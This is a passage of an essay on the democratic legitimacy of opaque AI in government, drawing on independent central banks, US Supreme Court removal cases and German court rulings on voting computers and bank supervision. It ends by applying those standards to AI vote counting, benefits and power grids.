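He first imagines a town whose charter requires a public meeting before any new law. The council advertises the meeting widely and welcomes everybody, but holds it somewhere people can reach only by helicopter. This plainly breaks the spirit of the charter. A government does much the same if it calls its software comprehensible because anybody could, in principle, learn how it works in a few years. The people most exposed to welfare software are also among those least able to afford the training.

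But Chomanski also points out that voters know little about policy in general. One vote almost never changes an election, and studying farm subsidies or bank rules takes many hours, so it is rational for most people not to bother. When some cities gave residents mapping software for taking part in planning, participation did not rise, probably for this reason. If legitimacy required every citizen to understand every important decision, no modern state would be legitimate, whether or not it had replaced its caseworkers with neural networks.

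Danaher knows that people already depend on experts. He sees this as a compromise that society should escape if it can, and he worries that data mining will widen the gap between experts and everyone else. This is a reasonable reply, but it treats legitimacy as a matter of degree. A state with ill-informed voters would be less legitimate than an ideal democracy but more legitimate than a state run by software that no one could question. Opacity would then be one of several things that reduce legitimacy, and a government might make up for it in other ways.

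Step 3 is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. Citizens take part in politics mainly by arguing about aims, priorities and results, and Pamuk lists several things they can dispute without seeing inside a model: why the government set up the system, why it aims at one measure of success rather than another, how well it performs, and who gains and loses from it.

Pamuk is sceptical of technical explanations, including some that are easy to understand. Suppose parents learn from a child protection system that they could keep their child by quitting alcohol or moving house. They know what to do, but cannot tell whether the advice makes sense and will probably be afraid to ignore it. The explanation mostly gives the state more control over their lives.

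### Raz and authority as a service

Some theories of authority do not require public comprehension. The most influential is the service conception, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). For Raz, an authority exists to help people act on reasons they already have. It has authority over a person if she would follow those reasons better by obeying it than by working things out herself.

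Suppose a food safety agency orders restaurants to keep raw chicken below a certain temperature. A restaurant owner already has a strong reason not to poison her customers. Because she isn't a microbiologist, she will do better by following the order than by relying on her own judgement, even if she doesn't understand bacteria. Once she accepts the agency's authority, its order also replaces her own weighing of the risks, because if she obeyed only when she agreed, she would make the mistakes it was meant to prevent.

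Raz's test applies to one person and one subject at a time. The agency might have no authority over a leading microbiologist on this question, and its expertise on chicken gives it no authority over tax. Even a completely opaque AI system could presumably pass the test if it reliably gave better orders than any agency.

The most serious objection comes from Estlund's example of the doctor. Her neighbour would follow his own reasons better if he obeyed her about smoking, but she still has no right to command him. Raz later answered part of this objection by excluding matters where it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. That covers many private choices, but a skilled investment adviser also has no right to give a client orders, even if the client would end up richer by obeying. Showing that someone gives good guidance therefore does not seem enough to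 show that they may rule.

The theory also fits some uses of government power better than others. An order about chicken guides the owner in doing something she already wants to do. A benefit refusal does not guide the claimant in this way, since it settles how much money she will get. Raz's defenders could say that the claimant has a reason to support a fair welfare system, and that accepting the refusal helps her do so. But she would then need grounds to believe the system is fair, which brings back a version of the demand for public justification.

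### Judging government only by results

Pure instrumentalism is the simpler view that a way of governing is legitimate to the extent that it produces good outcomes. Danaher doubts that anybody holds it, but arguments for government AI often come close to it.

Chomanski makes a good case for leaning in this direction. He imagines a queen, Oona, who judges criminal trials. She is harsher when she is hungry, and she likes to please the nobles. A sage begins to advise her on whether defendants are guilty but never explains why, and auditors find that the verdicts become more accurate. In another version, Oona becomes equally accurate through long experience but cannot always say how she knows. Most people would welcome her new skill. Chomanski argues that they should then also welcome her deferring to the sage, since the verdicts are just as accurate and the reasons just as obscure.

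The story assumes trustworthy auditors who know which defendants were really guilty. In many government decisions nobody has such knowledge, and people disagree about what a correct answer would be. Two doctors may differ over whether a woman with chronic pain is fit to work, and parliament has to decide how severe the pain must be for her to count as unfit. Nobody can judge a system's accuracy until someone has set that standard, and we can't work out who should set it from the quality of the system's results.

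Danaher raises a more familiar objection, that if only results counted, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. An instrumentalist can reply that the suffering of witnesses is also a bad result. But if everything people value about a fair procedure counts as a result, including receiving reasons, instrumentalism no longer gives any ground for ignoring those things.

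Even someone who cares only about the number of wrong decisions should care whether people can see the reasons for them. Suppose a hypothetical office handles 100,000 claims a year. Caseworkers would get 5% of them wrong, or 5,000, while an opaque model would get 3% wrong, or 3,000. Suppose also that appeals correct 60% of the caseworkers' mistakes, because people can see the reasons and dispute them, but only 20% of the model's. After appeals, 2,000 people would have wrong decisions under the caseworkers and 2,400 under the model, even though the model made fewer mistakes at first. A sufficiently accurate model would reverse this result.

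### The requirement that survives

Danaher's step 4 is too strong. Chomanski suggests a weaker version, in which a lack of comprehension is some reason to doubt a government's legitimacy and puts the burden on the government to justify its actions. This is sensible, though it leaves open what people need to comprehend.

The arguments above support the view that a government using an opaque system must be able to justify using it, in terms that the people subject to it can understand and dispute with reasonable help. They need to know what the system is for, what it aims at, who gains and loses, how often it goes wrong and who can overrule it, but not how it works inside. If the system leads the government to punish someone or refuse her something the law entitles her to, she also needs grounds in her own case that she can contest. If the system cannot supply those grounds, a person who can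 must decide her case afresh. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) similarly argues that people who want decisions they can challenge should ask for justifiable algorithms rather than transparent ones.

This requirement is much weaker than Danaher's, but some governments would fail it. In March 2025 the US State Department announced a policy called "Catch and Revoke", which uses AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. Pamuk reports 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The government gave the students no evidence and did not explain how it was using the AI. The policy would fail even if the software were a simple keyword search. The opaque grid controller could pass if its operator published the controller's aims and blackout record and a regulator could switch it off. The welfare office would pass only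 if a tribunal with the power to reverse the refusal examined the woman's medical evidence itself and told her what it found.

Citizens would still depend on experts for one part of this justification. Anyone can understand the claim that a system wrongly refuses three people in a hundred, but few people could measure that rate or tell whether someone else had measured it honestly. Danaher would see this as a gradual return to epistocracy. But measuring the error rate does not entitle an expert to decide whether it is acceptable. Citizens and their representatives can decide that without understanding the model.

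## How independent expert agencies are justified to a public that cannot follow them

People with a variable mortgage pay more every month when their central bank raises interest rates, and very few could explain how the bank chose the new rate. They did not elect its policymakers, and in many countries no minister can give them orders. Most democracies accept this arrangement. It is the closest precedent for governing through AI systems that citizens cannot follow, so it matters whether the reasons for accepting it are good.

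An independent agency, such as a central bank, is a public body that holds delegated power but is neither elected nor directly run by elected officials. *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) places regulators, standard-setting boards and specialised courts in the same category. *Reversing delegation* (Thatcher, 2022) notes that governments have given these bodies wide powers since the 1980s. They now set interest rates, regulate markets and write rules for international trade.

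### Why politicians give power away

The need for expertise explains why governments employ experts, but not why they let them decide on their own. A health minister who can't interpret a drug trial could hire pharmacologists, listen to their advice and still decide which medicines are safe. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, points out that politicians manage to write very detailed tax laws, and that parliaments and ministries hire experts all the time.

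Delegation also saves legislators time and lets them avoid blame for unpopular decisions, but these are rather poor reasons for citizens to support it. If a minister hands decisions about hospital closures to a commission so that voters will blame the commission, the government becomes harder to hold to account.

Majone thinks the main reason for having independent agencies today is credible commitment, meaning the ability to make a promise that others believe. Elected governments are bad at this because they gain little from policies whose benefits arrive after the next election, and no parliament can stop the next one from changing its laws.

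Suppose a company is considering building a water treatment plant that will take 30 years to pay for itself. Once it has built the plant, it can't move it, so a government facing an election could win votes by capping the price of water at a level that covers the running costs but not the investment. Because the company can foresee this, it may never build the plant. A regulator with a fixed term and no election to win can more believably promise a fair price. Majone cites economic historians who explain the creation of American state utility commissions this way. Cities regulated utilities throughout the nineteenth century, but between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty states set up commissions, apparently because companies did not trust the cities to keep their rules stable.

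Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe an agency's freedom as its "zone of discretion", which is the power it receives minus the means its creators keep for steering or overruling it. Politicians who mainly want technical help tend to keep strong controls, while those who want to bind their successors give the agency broad powers and keep few controls. An agency with an almost unlimited zone of discretion is what Majone calls a trustee, and it can govern even its creators. The European Court of Justice acts as a trustee when it interprets the European Union's founding treaty, because its rulings bind the governments that signed the treaty.

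The controls that let the public correct an agency also make its promises less believable. These theories explain why politicians delegate, but do not show that they are right to do so. Governments sometimes set up agencies largely because other countries have them.

### How a central bank answers to people who know no economics

Central banks are the standard example of credible commitment because governments are tempted to create inflation before elections. A simple formula shows why. Suppose that in an imaginary country, with every figure in per cent,

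unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose workers and employers have agreed wages for the year on the assumption that prices will rise by 2%. An election is coming, so the government cuts interest rates. People borrow and spend more, and prices rise by 4%. Firms earn more for their goods while wages stay as agreed, so they hire more people. If each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, unemployment falls from 5% to 4%. After the election, workers expect 4% inflation and bargain for pay rises to match. Unemployment returns to 5%, but inflation stays at 4%. If a later government brings inflation back to 2% while everybody still expects 4%, unemployment will rise to 6% until people adjust.

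An honest government has the same problem, because workers know that every government feels this temptation and may expect 4% inflation from the start. If the government then keeps inflation at 2%, people will lose their jobs. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this trap in 1977. Real economies are much less tidy than the formula, but governments do feel the temptation. White House recordings show President Richard Nixon pressing Arthur Burns, chair of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed), for easier money before the 1972 election.

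American politicians understood the danger long before economists modelled it. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts recalls that the Continental Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless. Congress responded by giving the job of keeping the currency sound to a bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders.

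The Fed has a similar purpose but many more links to elected government. Congress sets its goals of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Since 2012 the Fed has publicly defined stable prices as inflation of 2% a year. In Britain the finance ministry chooses the target, also 2%, and the Bank of England decides how to reach it.

A Fed committee votes on interest rates at eight scheduled meetings a year. It announces the result and the names of any dissenters the same day, and publishes minutes three weeks later. The chair testifies to both houses of Congress twice a year. The president nominates the seven governors, the Senate confirms them, and they serve staggered 14-year terms, so a president normally fills only two seats in four years. A president can remove a governor only "for cause". The link to voters is weakest for the committee members who come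 from regional banks, because no elected official appoints those members and commercial banks own the regional banks.

A bus driver who has never studied economics can still check quite a lot:

- whether inflation was close to 2%, using monthly figures from statisticians outside the Fed
- whether she agrees with the goal
- who voted for each decision, and whether the Fed's earlier forecasts came true
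- whether the chair gave straight answers to her representatives
- whether anyone has tried to dismiss a policymaker, and on what grounds

American consumer prices were 9.1% higher in June 2022 than a year earlier, and people could see without training that the Fed had missed its target. The driver couldn't work out how much of the inflation came from the Fed raising interest rates too late and how much from energy prices and supply problems. For that she depended on outside economists, who argued about it in public. She also depended on honest statistics. In August 2025 President Donald Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after it published weak jobs figures.

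The Fed is harder to check than the Bank of England because its goals can conflict. Raising interest rates lowers inflation but puts some people out of work. The Fed decides how many lost jobs are worth it, a value judgement that economics cannot settle.

There is some evidence that independence works. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation without slower growth or higher unemployment. The economist Adam Posen suggested that a powerful financial industry, which dislikes inflation, might cause both the independence and the low inflation, and comparing countries can't easily rule this out.

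### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may give power to people whom voters cannot remove. He would allow a legislature to delegate to a highly independent agency only if:

- the legislature can state a clear goal and check whether the agency meets it
- society has broadly settled on that goal
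- elected politicians would have trouble sticking to the goal themselves
- there is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and experts outside the agency can judge how it uses them
- the agency will not have to make major choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses
- the legislature has the capacity to oversee the agency

Tucker adds conditions on how to delegate. The legislature should write down the agency's purposes, powers and procedures, and the agency should publish the principles it will follow in using its discretion. The agency should be open enough for legislators to judge how well it is performing and whether the arrangement is still a good idea. The law should also settle in advance who decides what happens in an emergency that the agency's powers do not cover.

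Controlling inflation meets these conditions fairly well. Deciding how ill someone must be to receive disability support does not, because people disagree deeply about it and the answer determines who gets public money.

Most of Tucker's conditions concern things ordinary citizens can understand, such as whether the agency's goal is clear and whether the agency met it. Citizens can't judge for themselves whether the agency's tools are likely to work, so he insists on experts outside the agency.

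### Dahl's case against guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by experts "guardianship", an idea that goes back to Plato. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued that the United States had come close to it because small groups of officials and strategists had made the crucial decisions about nuclear weapons, while Congress and the public had very little say.

Dahl thought that guardians would need technical skill, an understanding of what is good for people, and the will to pursue it. Nuclear strategists had the technical skill to estimate how many missiles would survive an attack, but that gave them no special insight into whether a country may threaten to kill millions of civilians to prevent a war. Even their more factual judgements, such as how the Soviet leadership would react to a limited nuclear strike, rested on guesswork, because nobody had fought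 a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. As Rost summarises Dahl's wider case, the knowledge and virtue guardians would need are practically impossible to find, and no identifiable group has ever shown that it has them.

Defenders of independent agencies reply that delegation differs from guardianship. A patient who lets a surgeon operate can refuse the operation or choose another surgeon, and a parliament that can rewrite the central bank's law is still in charge. Dahl accepted this distinction, but the nuclear case suggests that it can become weak in practice. Congress always had the legal power to cut the weapons budget or change the law, but its members rarely had the information or confidence to overrule the strategists. The right to take power back protects the public only if someone outside the agency can tell when to use it.

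In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl proposed that about a thousand randomly selected citizens might study one difficult issue for perhaps a year and then announce their conclusions. He did not conclude that uninformed voters should choose missile designs.

### Checks without political contest

The European Union (EU) has prompted a long argument about whether checks on experts can stand in for elections. Critics say it has a "democratic deficit" because the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, is only distantly connected to voters. Majone would strengthen accountability and leave the regulators independent. He argues that most European voters want economic integration but oppose true political integration, so less partisan policy-making reflects what they want. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik also defended the EU, pointing to its many checks,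 including national governments, the directly elected European Parliament and the courts.

Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied in *Why There Is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006) that checks are no substitute for open competition for power. Voters form their opinions about chemical safety or bank regulation partly by hearing an opposition explain what it would do differently. If nobody campaigns for an alternative, a policy may match what people say they want only because they have never heard a case against it. Follesdal and Hix also reject the idea that regulation makes everyone better off, since a new competition rule can put one firm out of business and enrich another.

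Majone (2000), however, argues that a more politicised European Commission would find it harder to make credible commitments. He would prefer independent European agencies that work in networks with national regulators. Companies considering 30-year investments would probably agree with him.

The strength of the objection depends on how settled the goal is. Few parties campaign for 10% inflation, so voters lose little when a central bank takes the issue away from them. They lose more when experts decide a question on which parties would offer real alternatives, such as how much privacy to give up for cheaper online services.

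### Capture and growing mandates

An agency that is independent of politicians may become too close to the industry it regulates, a problem known as capture. The industry follows every decision, hires former officials and supplies much of the agency's information, while the public hardly notices it. Justice Neil Gorsuch gives an early example in his concurrence in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). In 1925 William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman with close ties to lumber companies in the north-west, joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. An FTC investigation had embarrassed those companies, and Gorsuch thinks Humphrey got the job more through party loyalty than expertise.

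Agencies also tend to take on new tasks. Congress set up the FTC in 1914 mainly to prevent unfair methods of competition, and the agency now enforces about 80 statutes. Central banks bought large amounts of bonds after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) also began supervising the eurozone's largest banks, and Germany's constitutional court later accepted this role within limits. The bus driver can compare inflation with the 2% target, but she has no equally simple way to judge bank supervision before a bank fails.

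Defenders of agencies can fairly reply that ministers have donors and friends in industry too. Elected legislators gave the FTC those statutes, so the growth of its mandate was partly a democratic choice. In many countries, courts can overturn an agency's decision if its reasoning is inadequate. These replies show that political control would not cure capture. They do less to answer the worry about growth, because an agency suited to one clear goal may be poorly suited to the value judgements that come with ten more.

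### The American turn against independence

President Franklin Roosevelt fired Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioner William Humphrey in 1933 over political differences. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled for Humphrey's estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, holding that Congress could forbid presidents to remove FTC commissioners except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress later created many agencies on this model.

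In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in his favour and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice Roberts's argument for the majority is about accountability. The Constitution gives executive power to one president, who cannot enforce every law alone and so acts through officers. If the president can remove those officers at will, they answer to the president, who answers to the voters. Otherwise, Roberts argues, power is spread among people whom voters cannot hold accountable, and nobody knows whom to blame. He also denies that independence takes agencies out of politics, and says it often just makes them more obedient to Congress.

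Under this theory, the public needs to understand very little. A voter who knows nothing about competition law can still know who is president. But she has only one vote every four years to judge the president's record on competition, nuclear safety, war and taxes, and a president in a second term cannot stand again. Dismissal at will also weakens the debate that Bovens includes in accountability, because the president can fire an officer without asking her to explain anything. Under the old law, the president had to name a fault, and a court could examine whether it existed.

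Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argues that some decisions should depend on expertise, judgement and the public good, not only on who holds office. Her examples include nuclear energy, the money supply and workplace safety. She accepts that answering to the president is valuable, but says that stability and impartiality matter too. She also denies that the FTC was ever beyond presidential influence, since presidents chose its chair and had a say in its budget, and its priorities changed from one administration to the next.

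Sotomayor thinks other safeguards will fail without protection against dismissal. For example, no more than three of the FTC's five commissioners may belong to one party, but a president can get around this limit by firing everyone from the other party. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two members left.

Gorsuch has a point that the old ideal of the neutral expert was never very realistic. Experts cannot tell us what counts as "unfair" competition without making value judgements, and by Tucker's conditions the FTC is a weaker candidate for independence than a central bank. But the majority's rule depends on whether an agency exercises executive power, not on how clear its goal is or how well outsiders can check its work, and it probably covers nuclear safety as well as competition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal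 Protections* (2026), members of dozens of commissions now probably serve at the president's pleasure. Gorsuch himself worries that the president now also controls the power Congress gave these agencies to make rules and judge disputes.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court ruled 5 to 4 that Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. President Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over an allegation that she had claimed two homes as her principal residence in mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the Fed. No president had tried to fire a Fed governor before.

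Roberts, this time joined by the Court's three liberal justices and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, wrote that a president needs a substantial reason to remove a governor, and must first tell her what the evidence is and let her respond. Otherwise a president could use any past misstep as a pretext, and governors would have this in mind when they voted. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether Cook had done anything wrong.

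The majority held that the Fed's protection is constitutional because the Fed follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and presidents did not control. Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but asked, in her *Slaughter* dissent, why only bodies that influence monetary policy should benefit from this history. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

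Economists would defend the Fed's independence by pointing to the temptation to inflate, and a similar argument applies to other agencies. A president may also be tempted to keep electricity prices low before an election, or to go easy on a dangerous factory in a state he needs to win. Eighteenth-century precedents may show that the Constitution permits an agency to be independent, but they give citizens today little reason to trust the agency.

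### Europe keeps its independent agencies

In the EU, independence is often a legal requirement. The treaties forbid the European Central Bank from taking instructions from any government, and every member state must agree to change the treaties. EU law also requires member states to have independent regulators for data protection, energy and telecommunications.

In 2010 the European Court of Justice rejected Germany's argument that democracy required its federal states to keep political control of the offices that enforced data protection law against private companies. The court held that a democracy can have public authorities outside the ordinary ministerial hierarchy, provided that they obey the law and courts can review their decisions. Parliaments could still appoint the authorities' heads, define their powers and require them to report.

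The American and European courts both tried to connect experts to voters. Roberts relies on the president's power to dismiss officials, while the European judges rely on laws, appointments, reports and courts. The European approach requires more of parliaments, which have to read the reports and know what to ask. It can also fall short because governments sometimes politicise independent bodies or take their powers back, a trend that Thatcher examines.

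### What this means for an expert agency for AI

If Congress created an agency to license powerful AI models, write binding safety rules and fine developers who broke them, the president could almost certainly fire its leaders at will, because the Court treats powers to enforce laws against private parties as executive. The agency would find it hard to claim the Fed's exception. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents when it considers other agencies, and AI regulation has none.

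Anyone proposing an American AI agency should therefore not promise that its expertise will keep it out of politics. Companies and citizens should expect its enforcement to change with each administration, or sooner. Congress could still require Senate approval of the agency's leaders and set procedures for making new rules. It could also require a minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, before the agency could act. But the Congressional Research Service warns that these voting rules can leave an agency unable to act. A president who wanted no AI regulation could fire enough members to cause this.

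A body that only informs has more room for independence. Roberts writes that Congress may set up independent agencies to help it with its own functions. Such a body could perhaps test AI systems, investigate accidents and publish its findings, while a separate agency under the president handled enforcement. Its experts could embarrass a president who ignored them, but they could not stop an AI system themselves.

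European governments could create a more independent AI regulator. The EU's AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce it to act independently, but the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most powerful general-purpose models, is part of the Commission. Majone's concern about a politicised Commission applies to the Office, and his remedy would be a separate agency. The EU's courts have long limited how much discretion its institutions may give such agencies, so a strong one might need a treaty change. Follesdal and Hix would ask who would then campaign for a different AI policy, and how voters could choose it.

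Any joint American and European scheme for inspecting AI would have to accommodate this difference. The American inspectors could be fired immediately for disagreeing with the president, while their European colleagues might be legally required to ignore instructions from their own governments.

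## One court's two standards: voting machines and bank supervision

European courts generally let experts govern as long as parliaments and judges can keep them in check. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has made one exception, ruling in 2009 that every citizen must be able to check how an election was counted. In 2019 it allowed officials whom no minister can instruct to supervise Germany's largest banks, although hardly any citizen could check their work. The same chamber decided both cases, but Andreas Voßkuhle was the only judge who sat in both.

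### The voting machines of 2005

In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. Voters pressed keys on a panel under a copy of the ballot paper, and a small display showed their choice. The machine stored each vote on a removable memory module, then added up the votes at the end of the day and printed the totals. There were no paper ballots, so a recount meant having a machine read the same memory again.

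The Federal Constitutional Court (2009) described the approval process for these machines. Germany's national measurement institute tested a sample of each type against official guidelines. The Interior Ministry then approved the type and, about a month before the vote, authorised its use. Nedap declared that the machines it delivered matched the samples. The ministry refused to release the test reports to the public, citing the company's trade secrets.

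Two men challenged the election, arguing that nobody could tell whether the machines in a polling station ran the software that the institute had tested. Each machine displayed a checksum, a number computed from its program that ought to change if anyone altered the program. But the machine's own software computed that number, so a tampered program could display the expected one. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the Court about 2006 tests of a similar Dutch model. The tests showed that someone with a little technical knowledge and brief training could swap a storage chip in under five minutes, and that an altered program could move votes from one party to another.

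The German parliament, the Bundestag, had already rejected both men's objections in 2006, reasoning that people may presume a system works if officials have examined it beforehand in a special procedure. The ministry said official tests replaced public monitoring for this part of the election. Both were defending official testing as a substitute for public understanding, much as a ministry today might defend an AI system because an approved auditor has tested it.

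### Why official care was not enough

The Court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". It based this rule on the constitution's commitments to democracy, republican government and the rule of law. It reasoned that elections in a republic concern all citizens, so monitoring them must also be the citizens' task.

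Parliament and the government have a duty to organise elections properly, but the Court held that this duty is not enough to make an election legitimate. Voters hand power to their representatives in an election, and they must be able to check for themselves that this happened lawfully. If they had to rely on the state's care, they would be trusting people whose own authority depends on elections. Public checking also lets honest officials refute unfounded suspicions.

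The Nedap machines failed because neither voters nor polling officials could check that votes were recorded correctly. Voters could see on the display that the machine had registered a vote, but not what it had stored. Officials could compare the number of voters with the number of votes, but they couldn't tell whether the machine had credited the votes to the right parties. The Court also worried about scale, because forging paper ballots takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery, while one faulty program can affect every machine that runs it.

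Official testing, seals, guarded storage and criminal penalties could not make up for this. The Court thought publishing the test reports, or even the source code, would help little, because only specialists can evaluate them and the tests happen long before anyone votes. It therefore left open whether the ministry should have released the reports.

The Court allowed limited exceptions to public checking, such as postal voting, which nobody can watch but which lets more people take part. It found no comparable reason to exempt the Nedap machines. They prevented some counting errors, but so could a machine that also kept a paper record. Ballot secrecy did not require concealing how a machine processed a vote from the voter who cast it. The machines were fast, but Germany usually has a provisional result within hours anyway, and the constitution does not require one on election night.

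The Court did not require citizens to understand how a voting computer works in order to check the result. It suggested that a machine could print each vote on paper for the voter to check and officials to keep for a recount, or that voters could mark paper ballots for a scanner to count.

The Court nevertheless let the 2005 election stand. There was no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or been manipulated, so it considered any effect on the distribution of seats marginal at most. It also gave weight to keeping an elected parliament in office, and noted that the law had been unclear at the time. One of the complainants had already pointed out that the machines removed the means of proving manipulation. The lack of evidence was therefore not very reassuring, but it would also have been hard to justify repeating the vote in whole constituencies because manipulation was merely possible.

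### How the Court accepted independent bank supervisors

The later case concerned the ECB's supervision of the eurozone's largest banks and the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles large banks that fail. Neither may take instructions from a government. Several Germans complained to the Court that this violated their right to democracy, which protects citizens from public power that they can neither authorise nor influence. *German Judges Reopen Old Wounds Over Scope of ECB Powers* (Matussek, 2019) reports that ECB supervision covered 118 banks, 21 of them German, while the German regulator BaFin still supervised about 1,400 smaller lenders.

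German voters normally elect parliament, parliament passes laws and influences the government, and ministers can give officials orders. Independence removes the power to give orders. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that a state can partly make up for this in other ways, and held that what matters is how effective democratic control is overall, not what form it takes (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2019). But any reduction in that control needs a justification, has limits, and must not undermine popular sovereignty, a point on which the judges cited Tucker's *Unelected Power*. Some tasks are so politically important that the government may not give up responsibility for them at all.

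The justification for independent supervision was that it would be more effective, and that it would protect supervisors from political pressure and interference by banks. The Court was uneasy because the ECB already had wide powers over monetary policy. It found the arrangement "still acceptable", in the words of the Federal Constitutional Court's *If interpreted strictly, the framework for the European Banking Union* (2019), an English summary of the ruling. Governments still help choose the ECB's decision-makers, and the ECB must obey detailed laws. The Court also counted several safeguards as compensation:

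- **Legal review.** A bank can ask a review board inside the ECB to examine a decision, and the board must give its opinion within two months. The bank can also go to the EU's courts.
- **Answering to EU institutions.** The ECB sends them an annual report, and must answer questions from the European Parliament and eurozone finance ministers. The EU's auditors examine how efficiently it is run.
- **Answering to national parliaments.** The Bundestag receives the annual report, can send written questions, and can invite the head of the supervisory board to a discussion. The Court said the ECB must comply with these requests.
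- **Power to change the law.** EU lawmakers can amend the system or abolish it.

The judges admitted that reports and hearings don't restore the influence that voters lose. Reports and hearings instead help others assess the ECB's work, challenge it in court, and decide whether to keep the system. These safeguards depend on parliament using them, and the Court expected the Bundestag to make full use of its rights.

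Germans also have less power to change the law than it may seem. The Bundestag cannot amend an EU regulation by itself. The Court acknowledged that the German government has limited influence over the Single Resolution Board because other governments can outvote it. The German law professor Häde (2019) adds in the commentary *Das Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zur Bankenunion* that the judges read the EU rules more narrowly than the EU's court very probably would have. The German Court's approval would no longer cover the arrangement if the ECB acquired all banking supervision.

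### Why elections got the stricter rule

All the compensating checks in the banking case depend, directly or indirectly, on elected politicians, who write the law governing the supervisors, help choose them and question them. If a false count put the wrong politicians in power, those politicians would control these checks too. The Court relied on this in 2009 when it called elections the first and most important part of the chain that gives officials their authority. This dependence on elections best explains the difference between the two rulings.

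It does not fully explain why every citizen must be able to check, since rival parties could each send computer experts to inspect the machines. But if the experts disagreed, voters would have to decide whom to believe, and most would probably believe their own party's expert. Paper ballots that anybody can count give the losing side a better reason to accept the result.

The cases also differ in reversibility, though only in one sense. The Single Resolution Board can wind up a bank between Friday evening and Monday morning, and nobody can easily undo that, but the law behind the Board can change, which was what mattered to the judges. An election is harder to reverse because the winners control the law until the next one. Even a successful complaint is unlikely to reverse the result, as the Court showed when it refused to order a rerun of any part of the 2005 vote.

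The visibility of results explains less of the difference between the court's two standards. A false election result can look exactly like a correct one, since there is no separate measure of what the voters wanted, but people can't easily see whether bank supervision is working either, at least until a bank fails.

In both cases, a higher body could also review the decision. Voters could complain to the Bundestag and then to the Court, as these two men did. But a court can do little without evidence that is independent of the decision under review. Judges who examine a supervisor's decision have the bank's accounts and the supervisor's reasons, while in 2009 they had only the votes stored in the memory of the disputed machines.

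Finally, Germany could hold elections that the public could check, because paper ballots were cheap and already in use across most of the country. No form of bank supervision would let every citizen check it, although a minister could have kept the right to give orders. A government should therefore have a better reason for using an opaque AI system when a checkable system would do the job nearly as well.

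### Votes, benefits and power lines

The Court has not ruled on the three AI systems below, but its reasons can be applied to them.

| AI system | Does other authority depend on it? | Can people reverse its decisions? | Can people see its mistakes? | Is there a higher check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts votes | Yes | Rarely, once a parliament is in office | No, unless there is a separate record | Courts, if they have a separate record |
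| Sets benefits | No | Usually, through back payments, though hardship in the meantime is permanent | Partly, because many people never appeal | Tribunals, which can examine medical and pay records |
| Runs a power grid | No | Blackouts cannot be undone, but an operator can replace the system if its staff can still run the grid | Blackouts are obvious, but near misses are not | A regulator, if it can order a switch to another system |

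An AI vote counter without a paper record would fail the 2009 test, even if it made far fewer mistakes than human counters. A neural network would arguably be worse than the Nedap software, because experts with the source code and the weights might not be able to rule out a hidden fault.

The benefits system is closer to the banking case. Not every citizen would need to be able to check it, but parliament would have to justify using it and compensate for the weaker democratic control. Reports to parliament would not help a woman wrongly refused benefits, so she would need a tribunal. In the banking ruling, the Court said that German courts generally review officials' decisions on both the facts and the law. A tribunal that only asked whether the office had used the approved software would fall well short of that.

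A further limit applies if the system sets the amount of a benefit or decides how ill people must be to qualify. In 2009 the Court said that parliament itself must make the major decisions in fundamental areas, and these are probably among them. An AI system could calculate what each option would cost, and parliament could then vote on the options.

The power grid is the best candidate for the more lenient standard, because people can tell without an expert when their electricity is out, and the government's authority does not depend on the grid's software. But politicians should still decide whether hospitals or factories lose power first. The power to abolish the system would also be of little use if the last engineers who could run the grid without it had retired, so engineers would have to practise working without the AI, and the law could require this.

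### Checking a count without understanding the counter

The paper ballots that the Court suggested also let a small group of people check a computer's count without examining the computer.

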